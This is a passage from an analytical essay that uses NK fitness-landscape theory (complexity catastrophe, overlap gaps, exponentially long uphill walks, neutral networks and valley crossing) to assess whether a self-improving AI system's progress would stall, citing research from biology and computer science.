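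By the same formula, finding a design with a share *c* of the maximum fitness takes about 2<sup>*c*²*N*</sup> tests. Reaching half the maximum takes about 33 million tests with 100 parts and about 10<sup>75</sup> with 1,000. A cleverer searcher would do no better on this landscape, because testing some designs gives no information about the others.

The average contribution falls as the system grows, but the sum in the last column of the table rises from 30 to 429. This is a reason to be careful with the word "catastrophe". If an AI system's ability behaves more like a sum, a large system on a poor peak would still outperform a small one on a poor peak, even though it would be further from its own best design. We can't use the NK model to decide which measure suits AI, because its definition of fitness includes dividing by *N*.

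### Where the best designs lie

Complete interaction is an extreme case. In *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (August 2025), the mathematicians Wei-Kuo Chen and Si Tang study the case where *K* is a fixed fraction α of *N*. In their model, the parts form a ring, each part depends on the next *K* parts, and the contributions follow a standard normal distribution. Their results apply in the limit of very large *N*.

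The maximum fitness is √(2 ln 2) for every α above zero. So in the limit, a landscape where each part depends on 1% of the others has the same maximum as one where each part depends on all of them.

Chen and Tang also prove that for any margin below the maximum, however small, the landscape contains exponentially many designs within that margin, any two of which differ in about half their parts. At *K* = *N* − 1 with 1,000 parts, roughly 10<sup>20</sup> designs come within 0.04 of the maximum, but they are still very hard to find because there are about 10<sup>301</sup> designs in total.

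Two near-best designs are also either almost identical or far apart, a property called an overlap gap. If α is at least 1/2, two different designs that both reach 96% of the maximum must differ in at least a quarter of their parts. At 99% of the maximum, they must differ in at least 38% of their parts.

For *K* = *N* − 1, counting pairs of designs shows where these numbers come from.

1. About 2<sup>(1 − *c*²)*N*</sup> designs reach a share *c* of the maximum.
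2. Each of them has about 2<sup>*H*(*p*)*N*</sup> designs that differ from it in at most a fraction *p* of the parts, where *p* is below 1/2 and *H*(*p*) = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*).
3. Each of those nearby designs has a chance of about 2<sup>−*c*²*N*</sup> of also reaching the share *c*.

Multiplying the three gives the expected number of close pairs, 2<sup>(1 + *H*(*p*) − 2*c*²)*N*</sup>. If 2*c*² is greater than 1 + *H*(*p*), this number shrinks to zero as *N* grows. For *p* = 1/4, *H*(*p*) is 0.81, so there are no such pairs once *c* is above about 0.95.

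Because of this gap, a searcher can't move between near-best designs in small steps. To get from one design at 99% of the maximum to another without dropping below 99%, it would have to change at least 38% of the parts in a single step, or 380 parts in a system of 1,000.

The gap does not cause the complexity catastrophe. An ordinary adaptive walk at *K* = *N* − 1 with 1,000 parts stops at around a tenth of the maximum, long before it could reach the gap. The gap matters for searchers strong enough to get near the top. Researchers have linked similar gaps to the difficulty of other optimization problems.

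When α falls below 3 − 2√2 (about 0.17), the near-best designs can lie much closer together. At α = 0.1, two different designs at the very top need to differ in only about 0.6% of their parts. Chen and Tang prove that, for small enough α, paths exist between near-best designs if the searcher accepts somewhat lower fitness along the way.

Their path copies one good design into the other, a stretch of the ring at a time. Cutting designs A and B at the same two points and exchanging the pieces gives two mixed designs. Only the parts just before a cut get new contributions, and these parts are few if *K* is a small fraction of *N*. All the other contributions carry over unchanged into one mixed design or the other, so the two mixed designs together are nearly as fit as A and B together. Since A and B are both close to the maximum and no design can exceed it, neither mixed design can be far below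 it.

The theorem has limits that matter for AI. Each step may change up to about a tenth of the parts, which is a lot for one edit. If the two designs are within 0.1 of the maximum, α has to be below about 0.017. The bound on the fitness drop along the path contains an unspecified constant, so nobody can yet say how large the drop would be for a given system. The splicing argument relies on the ring, because with random partners a cut would disturb parts everywhere. The proofs also leave out systems in which *K* grows more slowly than *N*, which may be the most realistic case for software.

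### Changing the assumptions

In *Understanding and Attenuating the Complexity Catastrophe in Kauffman's NK Model* (1999), Solow, Burnetas and colleagues argue that the catastrophe follows from the model's mathematical assumptions and is not inevitable in evolution. They report that relaxing any one of those assumptions weakens the catastrophe.

One assumption is that fitness is the average contribution. Solow and colleagues tried other rules, with contributions spread evenly between 0 and 1. They calculated the fitness that a typical peak approaches as *N* grows and checked the results on 1,000 random landscapes for each setting.

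| Fitness of the whole | No interactions (*K* = 0) | Every part affects every other (*K* = *N* − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Best contribution only | 1 | 1 |
| Worst contribution only | 0 | 0 |

The catastrophe disappears if only the best contribution counts. This is weak reassurance, because a system of 96 parts already averages 0.995 under that rule at *K* = 0, which leaves interactions almost no room to help or harm. The result is more worrying if only the worst contribution counts. Fitness then falls to zero as the system grows, even without interactions, because a larger system is more likely to contain a part with two bad options. A program that fails whenever any one component fails is closer to this rule than to the average, so its designers could run into trouble as it grows even with S1 and S4 both false.

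Another assumption is that every part has the same number of partners. *Evolutionary Consequences of Selected Locus-Specific Variations in Epistasis and Fitness Contributions* (1999), by Solow, Burnetas and colleagues, tests three modified models. Kauffman's conclusion held in the model that changed the amount of interaction and in the one that changed its distribution. The third model gave a condition under which strong interaction at certain positions *raises* fitness. Uneven interaction is therefore not enough to overturn Kauffman's conclusion, and S1 is too vague unless it specifies which parts interact and how their contributions combine.

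In *Overcoming Complexity Catastrophe*, Chanda and Yayavaram (2021) change how the searcher moves on the same landscape. It still makes incremental changes but follows a rule based on taking turns, and at high *K* it reaches higher fitness than Kauffman's walkers did. At *K* = *N* − 1, a rule like this can reach higher fitness only by testing more designs.

### Growing a system one part at a time

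Small modules keep the peaks high, and Altenberg points out that they can also make the search landscape smooth. Each block contributes independently of the others, so exchanging whole blocks between two designs amounts to a search on a smooth landscape. But this helps only if somebody knows where to draw the boundaries between blocks.

A system might find such boundaries without looking for them. In *Evolving Better Representations through Selective Genome Growth* (1994), Altenberg built systems up one part at a time and kept only the parts that didn't lower fitness. The model separates the parts (genes) from the functions they affect. Fitness is the average performance on 31 functions, each with a random value between 0 and 1 for every combination of states of the genes that affect it. Altenberg repeated these steps until the system had 31 genes:

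1. Create a new gene that affects a random number of functions, anywhere from 1 to 31, and choose those functions at random.
2. Reject the gene if it lowers fitness. Otherwise keep it.
3. Take a greedy walk to the nearest peak by changing the states of the existing genes.

For comparison, Altenberg also ran the procedure without the rejection step.

Altenberg found that the first genes to survive affected about 16 functions each on average, and that the average for new genes fell towards 1 as the system grew. A new gene gives a new random value to every function it affects, and once most functions perform well, a new value is usually worse. A gene that affects many functions will then almost certainly lower fitness, so genes with few effects are more likely to survive even though the procedure does not favour them directly. Fitness kept rising throughout the system's growth with the rejection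 step, but without it, progress more or less stopped once every function had genes affecting it.

The finished systems had an average fitness of about 0.89, compared with an average of 0.67 for the best design on an ordinary landscape without interactions. Altenberg calculated that a searcher would have to sample more than two million such landscapes to expect a peak as high as 0.89, whereas growing a system took about 3,000 fitness evaluations.

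Having few interactions explains only part of this success. Altenberg kept the pattern of interactions in the finished systems but replaced the random values with new ones, and the highest peaks became much lower. The growth process had picked genes that suited these particular functions. In 77% of 304 landscapes, it also left the system with a design fitter than every peak found from 250 other starting points.

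Most of the improvement came from adding genes, not from the walks between additions, so the process in effect built a peak instead of climbing one. The stalling argument's assumption that the landscape exists before the search begins, and that the searcher cannot affect its shape, therefore does not hold here.

The experiment also shows a tension between two premises of the stalling argument: that a system keeps a change only if it helps (S2), and that interactions multiply as the system grows (S4). Altenberg's procedure applies nearly the same test as S2 to new parts, and later parts interact less than earlier ones. If a self-improving AI system can add components as well as modify them, S2 gives a reason to doubt S4.

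Altenberg's systems had some advantages that a real one may lack. The problem was already divided into 31 functions that could improve separately, and Altenberg acknowledges that some search spaces may have no such division. The procedure could also draw on new genes with few side effects whenever it needed them. The early genes, which affect many functions, stay in place while everything else comes to depend on them. They resemble the central parts of the star pattern, which are very hard to change later.

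Altenberg notes that the results are still a reason not to apply averages over random landscapes to systems that somebody has built or selected. A random landscape with the same *N* and *K* as a piece of software may be a poor guide to how easily that software can improve.

Engineered software could keep *K* small at the level of modules as it grows, provided that its developers keep the interfaces between modules narrow. Kauffman thought that ordinary programs evolve poorly. In *The Sciences of Complexity and "Origins of Order"*, he invites readers to scramble the instructions of a standard program and try to evolve it into one that calculates something complex, and he adds that more compact code is more sensitive to each small change. But this thought experiment is about random edits to single instructions. Instructions inside one function depend heavily on each other, even in a program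 whose modules interact little.

S4 seems most plausible for the weights of a neural network, because changing one weight alters the inputs to everything downstream, and a larger network has more parts downstream. But S2 is a poor description of how developers search for good weights. Training changes most of the weights at once, using an estimate of which direction improves performance, rather than adjusting one weight at a time and keeping the adjustments that help.

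## Landscapes where no peak is reached in reasonable time

Premise S3 of the stalling argument holds that small improving steps soon end at a peak far below the best design. They do end soon on the random landscapes described so far. But Artem Kaznatcheev showed in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* that on some landscapes a walker can improve for an exponential number of steps without reaching any peak. Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, call this a less well-known way for local search to fail than getting stuck on a poor peak.

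A self-improving system on such a landscape would keep improving without reaching its best possible design in any reasonable time, even though such a design must exist because the landscape is finite. This result gives no reason to expect the improvements to speed up.

### One peak, no traps and a very long climb

The clearest cases are *semismooth* landscapes, which contain no reciprocal sign epistasis. A semismooth landscape has one peak, and so does every smaller landscape made by holding some of its parts fixed.

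This guarantees a short route to the top. If we hold fixed the parts of a design that already match the peak and vary only the others, the peak is the only peak of this smaller landscape. So unless the design is already the peak, at least one of the remaining single-part changes improves it. That change brings the walker one part closer to the peak, and repeating the argument gives a route of at most *N* steps.

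But a walker can't tell which improvements belong to the short route. Here is a semismooth landscape with three parts:

| Design | 000 | 100 | 110 | 010 | 011 | 111 | 101 | 001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Each design in the row differs from the next in one part, so a walker can visit all eight and improve at every step. The first three steps change only parts 1 and 2. Then part 3 changes, and the walker goes back through the same settings of parts 1 and 2 in reverse order. With a fourth part, the walker would take the same seven steps, change part 4, and then retrace the settings of the first three parts in seven more steps.

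If each added part doubles the length of the walk and adds one step, a walk with *N* parts can take 2<sup>*N*</sup> − 1 steps. With 50 parts, that is about 10<sup>15</sup> steps, or about 36 years at a million steps a second. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez (2024), in *When is local search both effective and efficient?*, credit the construction to Klee and Minty.

The reluctant walker takes this entire route, because the next design in the row is always the smallest available improvement. The greedy walker goes straight from 000 to 001. However, Cohen, Cooper and colleagues (2020), in *Steepest ascent can be exponential in bounded treewidth problems*, describe a similar construction that defeats the greedy walker. With four parts and one choice of values, its route is:

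| Design | 0000 | 1000 | 1100 | 1110 | 1111 | 0111 | 0011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 14 |

The peak, 0011, is two steps from the start. Changing part 3 gives 0010, with a fitness of 1, and then changing part 4 reaches the peak, with a fitness of 14. The greedy walker misses this route because changing part 1 first raises fitness by 2, while changing part 3 raises it by 1. Each further pair of parts doubles the length of the greedy walk and adds two steps, so with 100 parts the walk takes about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> steps, even though the two-step route still exists.

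Choosing uphill steps at random doesn't always help either. Kaznatcheev adapted a theorem by Matoušek and Szabó to show that, on some semismooth landscapes, a random uphill walk almost always takes at least e<sup>*cN*<sup>1/3</sup></sup> steps for some positive constant *c*, which grows faster than any fixed power of *N*. These landscapes each have only one peak, so counting peaks would not reveal the problem.

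### Why a cleverer method may not help

Perhaps the searcher should stop climbing one step at a time and use a better method. To study how hard it is to find a peak by any method, Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis defined a class of problems called *polynomial local search*, or PLS, in 1988. A problem belongs to it if three efficient procedures exist:

1. One produces a starting design.
2. One calculates the fitness of a design.
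3. One returns a fitter design, or reports that the current design is a local optimum.

"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A solver may use these procedures or work directly from the description of the landscape. A problem is *PLS-complete* if an efficient solution to it would give an efficient solution to every problem in the class.

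Kaznatcheev proved that finding a peak in the NK model is PLS-complete for *K* ≥ 2. The proof starts from a problem already known to be PLS-complete, which has a set of switches and a list of weighted either-or conditions, such as "switch 1 is on or switch 4 is off". The aim is to find a setting of the switches where flipping any single switch would not raise the total weight of the satisfied conditions.

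Kaznatcheev turned this into an NK landscape with one part for each switch and one extra part for each condition. Each extra part depends on the two switches in its condition, so *K* = 2 is enough. It contributes the condition's weight if the switches satisfy the condition, plus 1 if it is itself in state 1. All the extra parts are therefore in state 1 at any peak. Once they are, the remaining climb matches the original problem step for step.

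It follows, without any unproved assumption, that for *K* ≥ 2 some NK landscapes have starting designs from which *every* uphill route to a peak takes at least 2<sup>*cN*</sup> steps, for some positive constant *c*. No rule for choosing among improvements can avoid this. At *K* ≤ 1, however, known methods find even the global optimum efficiently.

The other consequence depends on a conjecture that some problems in PLS have no efficient solution. Kaznatcheev and Volgering report that most researchers believe it, but nobody has proved it. If it is true, no efficient method of any kind can find even a local peak on every NK landscape with *K* = 2.

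Even if better systems search better (premise A1), the theorem implies that greater intelligence would not make every landscape easy. But it does not establish whether a better searcher would be much faster on the landscape that AI developers face.

### How simple a hard landscape can be

The proof allows complicated patterns of interaction, so researchers have looked for the simplest patterns that still produce exponential walks. If the parts are drawn as dots, with lines joining those that interact, the easiest patterns are trees, which contain no loops. In *Representing Fitness Landscapes by Valued Constraints*, Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons (2019) proved that an uphill walk on a tree of *N* parts takes at most *N*(*N* + 1)/2 steps, whichever uphill steps the walker chooses. With 1,000 parts, the limit is 500,500 steps.

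The result requires every part to have only two states. With three states, even a simple chain of parts can have an exponentially long walk. A two-state landscape can also have one if its pattern of interactions contains loops, even if no part interacts with more than three others.

Researchers have found progressively simpler landscapes on which greedy walkers fail to reach a peak in reasonable time. In 2020, Cohen, Cooper and colleagues built one from a chain of overlapping groups of eight parts. *Exponential Steepest Ascent from Valued Constraint Graphs of Pathwidth Four* (2024) reduced the group size to five, and later constructions reduced it to three.

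*Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* (Cohen, Jeavons and colleagues, 2026) compares walks under different patterns. The table gives the number of steps from the worst starting design when each part has two states.

| Pattern of interactions | Longest walk | Greedy walk | Shortest walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *N* | *N* | *N* |
| One centre joined to all other parts | Proportional to *N*² | 2(*N* − 1) | *N* |
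| Tree | *N*(*N* + 1)/2 | Proportional to *N*² | *N* |
| Hierarchy of three levels | Exponential | At least proportional to *N*² | At most 3*N* − 1 |
| Chain of overlapping groups of three | Exponential | Exponential | Unknown |
| Chain of overlapping groups of four | Exponential | Exponential | Exponential |

In the three-level hierarchy, each part interacts only with parts above or below it on its own branch. The only hard examples in *Local search for valued constraint satisfaction parameterized by treedepth* (2024) had a number of levels that grew with the logarithm of *N*. The new example has three levels however large *N* is. It looks like a windmill, with one central part joined to many separate pairs.

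A windmill with 201 parts has 100 pairs. If the centre is frozen, no walk lasts more than 300 steps, because each pair can improve at most three times. One walk takes about 10<sup>16</sup> steps when the centre can change, because each added group of two pairs makes the centre switch on twice, and each time the smaller windmill can repeat its whole walk. Yet a route of at most 602 steps exists from every starting design.

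An AI system could have a similar pattern if many small components depended on one central choice, such as the training method. Revising that choice would reopen decisions developers had already settled. The length of any delay would depend on the order in which the system made its changes.

Always taking the largest gain can also slow the search. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez study landscapes whose parts can be ordered so that, once the earlier parts are right, the better state of the next part doesn't depend on the later ones. A random uphill walker has at least a 1/*N* chance of correcting the next part at each step, so it needs at most about *N*² steps on average. The greedy walker can take exponentially many steps because it keeps choosing larger gains elsewhere.

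On the last pattern in the table, the order of improvements can't shorten the walk. Kaznatcheev and Volgering built a landscape from modules of eight parts in which, from a certain starting design, exactly one improvement is available at every step. With *m* modules the walk takes 10(2<sup>*m*</sup> − 1) steps, or about 10<sup>16</sup> for 400 parts. They conjecture that groups of three always leave a short route.

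A searcher that knows which parts interact can solve this landscape easily. It works along the chain and, for each setting of the parts that connect to the next group, records the best setting of all the parts behind them. Each group has at most four parts, so the searcher compares at most 16 settings at a time. For 400 parts, it finds the global optimum, not just a peak, in about 6,400 comparisons. The restriction to small improving steps (S2) causes all the difficulty here, and a self-improving system that learned how its own parts interact could avoid this difficulty.

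### Worst cases and typical cases

All these results concern the worst case. They prove that hard landscapes exist, usually with a carefully chosen starting design, but not that such landscapes are common. Hwang and colleagues report that on random NK landscapes with a fixed *K*, the length of an adaptive walk grows only in proportion to *N*.

Small random changes can also make a hard landscape easier to search. One example is Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that the links between the groups have the greatest total weight. Each step of the search moves one point to the other group. In the worst case the search takes exponentially many steps, but according to *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut* (2023), Etscheid and Röglin proved that the expected number falls sharply when a little random noise is added to each weight.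 That number may still grow faster than any fixed power of the number of points, but it grows far more slowly than an exponential. *Local Max-Cut on Sparse Graphs* (2023) calls it a major open problem whether a fixed power is always enough to bound the expected number of steps.

Some kinds of local search can be slow even with noise. If the searcher may move up to three points at once, for example, the number of steps can exceed any fixed power of the problem size.

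Kaznatcheev justifies studying worst cases on the grounds that biologists have no sound basis for choosing a probability distribution over landscapes. That seems fair, and it applies to AI as well. But without such a distribution, we don't know how common hard landscapes are, so the theorems can't show that an AI system is likely to encounter one.

The hard examples also need contributions of very different sizes. In the windmill, the weights grow by a factor of 11 with each added group. Without such a range, a walk can contain exponentially many improvements only if most of them are tiny compared with the total gain.

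This matters in practice because AI developers measure ability with some error. Suppose they accept a change only if it raises fitness by at least 0.1% of the difference in fitness between the worst and best designs. They can then accept at most 1,000 changes. After that the system would appear to have stalled, even if it was still trillions of smaller improvements away from a peak.

### Improvement without an end in sight

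Kaznatcheev developed the biological side of the idea in a 2019 article in *Genetics*. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* describes interactions between genes as turning the mountain into a maze, so evolution can remain open-ended. Kaznatcheev also argued that on a hard landscape the advantage of nearby improvements has to shrink more slowly than exponentially, as a power law (in proportion to some power of the time elapsed).

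On a hard landscape, the best available gain cannot decline quickly. Suppose fitness values have 30 decimal places, and the best available gain starts near 1 and falls tenfold every 100 steps. After about 3,000 steps, the gain is smaller than the last decimal place, so the walker has reached a peak and the landscape was not hard. If the gain at step *t* is 1/*t* instead, it takes 10<sup>30</sup> steps to become that small. Other slow declines would also keep the walker from reaching a peak in reasonable time, so this argument alone doesn't show that the decline follows a power law.

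Open-ended gains may still be very slow. If the gain at step *t* is 1/*t*, the total grows roughly as ln *t*, and an observer would have trouble telling this from a stall.

The best-known evidence from nature is an experiment with the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* describes how researchers started 12 populations from one strain in 1988 and have moved 1% of each population to fresh growth medium every day. The conditions stay the same, so a changing environment can't easily explain continued improvement.

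Wiser and colleagues fitted two curves to the fitness of these populations over 50,000 generations. Both curves slow down, but one levels off and the other, a power law, has no upper limit. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* reports that the power law fitted much better. The power law also predicted later fitness accurately when fitted only to earlier data.

This agrees with Kaznatcheev's theory but doesn't confirm it. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* points out that a power law also arises in a much simpler model, where lineages with different helpful mutations compete and each mutation helps less in a fitter organism. Kaznatcheev acknowledges other difficulties. As few as 100 helpful mutations may have spread through a population in the first 20,000 generations, and even a smooth landscape with 1,000 parts would leave plenty of improvements after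 100 steps. The populations may also have crossed small valleys between measurements.

The essay *The computational complexity of progress* applies the idea to technology. It describes the laser as a difficult but straightforward invention, in which each step followed from the one before. Neural networks developed less directly. Video games created a market for graphics chips, which became cheap and turned out to suit deep learning. The essay suggests that planning from theory works well for problems like the laser, while many independent attempts work better for problems like neural networks.

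The contrast is plausible, but the essay's maze differs from Kaznatcheev's. In the essay, progress is slow because almost every change leads off the path. On Kaznatcheev's landscapes, a walker can find an improvement by testing at most *N* changes, but the climb is long because it takes so many improvements. The fitness of every design in Kaznatcheev's model also stays fixed, whereas the market for video games changed which computing methods were affordable.

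## Neutral networks and detours: ways off a peak without going down

A walker that accepts only improvements stops when no neighbour is better, even if some neighbours are equally good. Suppose a landscape with two parts has a fitness of 2 at 00, 2 at 10, 1 at 01 and 3 at 11. Neither neighbour of 00 is better, so a walker there is on a peak by the definition used so far. If it also accepts equal steps, it can move to 10 and then up to 11.

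A neutral network is a set of designs of equal fitness connected by single steps. A walker can move through the network without losing fitness until it reaches a design with a better neighbour. This requires only a small change to premise S2 of the stalling argument, so that the system keeps any step that does no harm instead of only steps that help. In a self-improving system's code, this could mean replacing ">" with "≥" in one line.

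### From word games to RNA

The idea grew out of a question about proteins. Maynard Smith (1962), in *Limitations of Molecular Evolution*, compared protein evolution to a game in which a player changes a word one letter at a time and each change must make another word. Some words, such as ALLY, ABLY, ABLE and AXLE, form islands that the player can't leave. There are 20<sup>50</sup> possible proteins of 50 amino acids, or about 10<sup>65</sup>. If most of them are useless, the useful ones might also form islands.

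Whether they do depends on the fraction *f* of sequences that work and the number *N* of single changes possible for each sequence. A protein has *fN* working neighbours on average. If *fN* is below 1, chains of working neighbours tend to die out after a few steps, and if it is above 1, they can continue indefinitely. A protein of 50 amino acids has 950 neighbours if any amino acid can replace any other, so slightly more than one working sequence in 950 would be enough. This assumes that working sequences are scattered at random. If they cluster, an even smaller fraction could be enough. Maynard Smith (1970) took up the argument again in *Natural selection and the concept of a protein space*, a letter to *Nature*.

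In the 1990s, Peter Schuster, Walter Fontana and colleagues studied RNA, a molecule whose folded shape a computer can predict from its sequence. They found that a few shapes are common and many are rare, and that any random sequence is close to sequences that fold into each of the common shapes. *Smoothness within ruggedness* (Huynen, Stadler and Fontana, 1996) describes how populations evolve on networks of sequences with the same shape. The populations split into groups that drift apart through the network while keeping the shape, so their eventual success depends much less on where they started.

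### Two NK models with ties

Ties almost never occur in the ordinary NK model, because each contribution is a random number with many decimal places. Two variants add them. In Barnett's NKp model, a fraction *p* of the contributions are zero. In the NKq model, each contribution takes one of only *q* values. Newman and Engelhardt proposed it in *Effects of neutral selection on the evolution of molecular species*, and Geard, Wiles and colleagues named it in *A Comparison of Neutral Landscapes*. The table shows their example of one part's contributions when *K* = 2.

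| States of the part and its two partners | NK | NKp (*p* = 0.75) | NKq (*q* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0.74 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 011 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 111 | 0.65 | 0 | 1 |

With 20 parts and *q* = 2, meaning each part's contribution to fitness can take two values, about a million designs share 21 possible fitness values. On ten such landscapes with *K* = 4, Newman and Engelhardt ran walkers that accept steps between designs of equal fitness, and they repeated this for larger values of *q*. The walkers ended at higher fitness when *q* was smaller.

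They explain this by the size of the networks. The largest networks spread through the whole landscape, so no design is far from one, and a walker on such a network can reach almost any region. Networks at higher fitness are smaller. Once the walker steps onto one that doesn't spread, it can climb only to the best design in the region around that network. How high the walker ends therefore depends largely on the fitness of the highest network that still spreads, and in the simulations the two rose and fell together.

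Part of the gain, though, comes from the spread of the contributions rather than from escaping peaks. Contributions of 0 or 1 are more spread out than numbers between 0 and 1, so good designs score higher whether or not there are any traps. At *K* = 0, where a search cannot get stuck, the peak averages 0.75 with *q* = 2 and 0.67 in the ordinary model. Geard and colleagues warn against comparing fitness values directly across the models for this reason.

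Neutrality also does not prevent the complexity catastrophe. Geard and colleagues ran 200 independent walkers on landscapes with 100 parts and values of *K* from 0 to 16. The walkers accepted steps that left fitness unchanged and ran for 1,500 generations, by which time their average fitness had levelled off. Their final fitness was highest at *K* = 4 on NK and NKq landscapes and at *K* = 8 on NKp landscapes, and it fell at higher values of *K*.

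Neutrality helps a walker little on the most rugged landscapes. At *K* = *N* − 1 with 100 parts and *q* = 2, each design's fitness is distributed like the share of heads in 100 coin tosses. A design with a fitness of 0.60 has on average 1.1 equal neighbours and 1.8 better ones. At 0.62, the averages are 0.4 and 0.6. Equal neighbours therefore become scarce at about the same fitness as better ones, so by Maynard Smith's rule the networks break into fragments at the fitness where a walker starts to need them.

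With *K* = 4, one change redraws only about five contributions, and a design with a fitness of 0.8 still has about 16 neighbours of equal fitness. Neutrality therefore weakens premise S3 mainly when parts interact moderately. S3 is the premise that small steps soon end at a poor peak.

The kind of neutrality also matters. Geard and colleagues found that on the most rugged NKp landscapes, all exact ties are between designs with zero fitness, so these ties don't help a walker that has already climbed. *Human search in a fitness landscape* (2019) reports that studies of such models disagree about how neutrality changes a landscape, but agree that it affects the search and that the usual measures of ruggedness miss it. Neutrality also occurs outside the NK model. Verel, Ochoa and Tomassini, in *Local Optima Networks of NK Landscapes with Neutrality*, describe neutral landscapes as common in difficult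 combinatorial problems.

On a neutral landscape, fitness stays flat while the walker wanders among equally fit designs, then jumps when it finds a better one. Newman and Engelhardt observed that the flat periods get longer as fitness rises, because fewer designs are better than the current one. A long flat period therefore doesn't prove that a search is stuck. Smith, Husbands and O'Shea, who studied evolutionary search in artificial life, point out that the population may be drifting through equally fit designs, and that there may be no local optima at all.

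### Crossing a valley or wandering to an exit

If no neutral route exists, a population can still cross a valley, because a few members may be less fit than the rest for a while. *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics* (van Nimwegen and Crutchfield, 1999) calculates how long this takes. Its simplest landscape has one peak with fitness σ, a valley where every design has fitness 1, and one exit to better designs, *w* changes away from the peak. The population has *M* members, and each part of a design mutates with probability μ per generation.

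The waiting time follows from four steps:

1. In each generation, about *wM*μ offspring take a first step from the peak towards the exit.
2. The descendants of such a mutant die out after about 1/ln σ generations, because members on the peak reproduce faster.
3. In that time, the chance that a particular further change occurs is about μ/ln σ.
4. The descendants need *w* − 1 further changes, in any order.

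The average wait is therefore roughly proportional to

(1/(*w*! *M* μ)) × (ln σ/μ)<sup>*w* − 1</sup>.

Because μ is usually tiny, the valley's width *w* affects the wait far more than its depth does. If μ is one in a million and the peak is 1% fitter than the valley, widening the valley from two changes to three multiplies the wait by about 3,300, while doubling the depth of a three-change valley multiplies it by only about four. Even if every genotype in the valley is lethal, the wait is finite, because all *w* changes can occur in a single offspring.

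This contradicts an analogy some biologists had drawn with physics, where the time a particle needs to cross an energy barrier grows exponentially with the barrier's height. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield argue that a population is different because it doesn't have to cross as a whole, and only a single line of descendants has to survive long enough to find a way across.

Wandering along a neutral network is much faster than crossing a valley. In simulated populations of 500, adding a valley two changes wide made the wait 50 to 250 times as long. In another example, each design has 60 equally fit neighbours, the peak is 1% fitter than the valley, μ is one in a million and the valley is three changes wide. By the time the population crosses the valley, it will have explored about a billion designs on its neutral network. If even one of those designs is next to a fitter one, the population will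 probably leave that way.

The calculation doesn't carry over directly to AI, because poor designs die out in nature, whereas a developer can keep a poor version of an AI system for as long as it seems useful. The depth of a fitness valley then stops mattering, but its width, meaning the number of changes needed to cross it, still matters. In a system with 1,000 two-state parts, about 500,000 designs are exactly two changes away and about 166 million are three away. Testing half a million designs may be practical if each test takes little compute, but not if each one requires training a new model.

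### Detours through other parts

A walker may also get around a valley by changing something else first, as in the earlier three-part example, where it changed part 3 and later changed it back. Krug and Oros call such a route indirect in *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023). A direct route changes only the parts that differ between the start and the target, once each.

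They ask when an uphill route exists on a House of Cards landscape, the most rugged kind. Only the order of the fitness values matters here, so we can express each as a rank between 0 (the worst design) and 1 (the best). Let β be the difference in rank between the start and the target. A route of ℓ steps is uphill if all the designs in between have ranks within that range and in rising order, which has a probability of

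β<sup>ℓ − 1</sup>/(ℓ − 1)!.

There are ℓ! direct routes, so the expected number of uphill ones is ℓβ<sup>ℓ − 1</sup>. This is close to zero for long routes unless β is very close to 1. It is about 10<sup>−20</sup> for 500 steps and β = 0.9.

Each indirect route is longer and therefore less likely to be uphill, but there are enormously more of them. For parts with two states, they create a threshold at the value of β where

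sinh(β)<sup>δ</sup> cosh(β)<sup>1 − δ</sup> = 1,

with δ the fraction of parts in which the two designs differ. Below the threshold, uphill routes almost never exist when *N* is large. Above it, the chance that one exists stays above some fixed positive value, and mathematicians expect it to approach 1.

A random starting design differs from the best design in about half its parts, which gives a threshold of about 0.72. If the conjecture is right, roughly the lowest 28% of designs have an uphill route to the best design, even on a completely random landscape. If only direct routes were allowed, the figure for designs with 1,000 parts would be about 1.2%. Starting higher makes an uphill route less likely because it leaves less room for fitness to keep rising.

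Most designs still have no uphill route to the top. This fits the view of Parks and colleagues that most high-fitness designs are inaccessible on strongly rugged landscapes. Even when a route exists, a walker is very unlikely to find it. Near the threshold, a typical route in a system of 1,000 parts has about 800 steps, but a random uphill walk on the same landscape ends after about seven. Detours therefore do little to help a blind walker on the most rugged landscapes, and S3 still holds there.

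Adding new parts can open exits too. Suppose a design on a House of Cards landscape is better than all its *N* neighbours, and the system gains *M* more parts that don't change the spread of fitness values. The design now has *M* new neighbours, and the chance that it still beats all of them is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + *M* + 1). Doubling the number of parts opens an exit from about half of all peaks. The next walk will also be short, though, so the system would have to keep adding parts to continue improving.

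Spare parts help much more if they can take over the work of other parts. Yang and Scarpino (2022), in *A Family of Fitness Landscapes Modeled through Gene Regulatory Networks*, studied a model in which a protein switches on each gene, which then makes another protein. Fitness depends only on which proteins end up present. They proved that a design with more genes than it needs for its proteins can reach every other design with the same proteins through a series of single changes, none of which alters fitness.

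They also proved that the best design can be reached from any other without a drop in fitness if the number of proteins relevant to fitness is at most one more than the number of genes. This holds for any rule that assigns fitness to sets of proteins, however rugged the resulting landscape. In the proof, they first rearrange the genes into two chains without lowering fitness. Changing a single gene then switches off one whole group of proteins and switches on another.

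Software engineers do something similar when they build a new component beside the old one and then change one setting to switch over. The program works throughout, and the last step is a small edit with a large effect. But an engineer prepares the switch deliberately, whereas a blind walker would have to find the right arrangement by chance. The theorem guarantees that a route exists, but not that a search will find it quickly.

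### What biologists have measured

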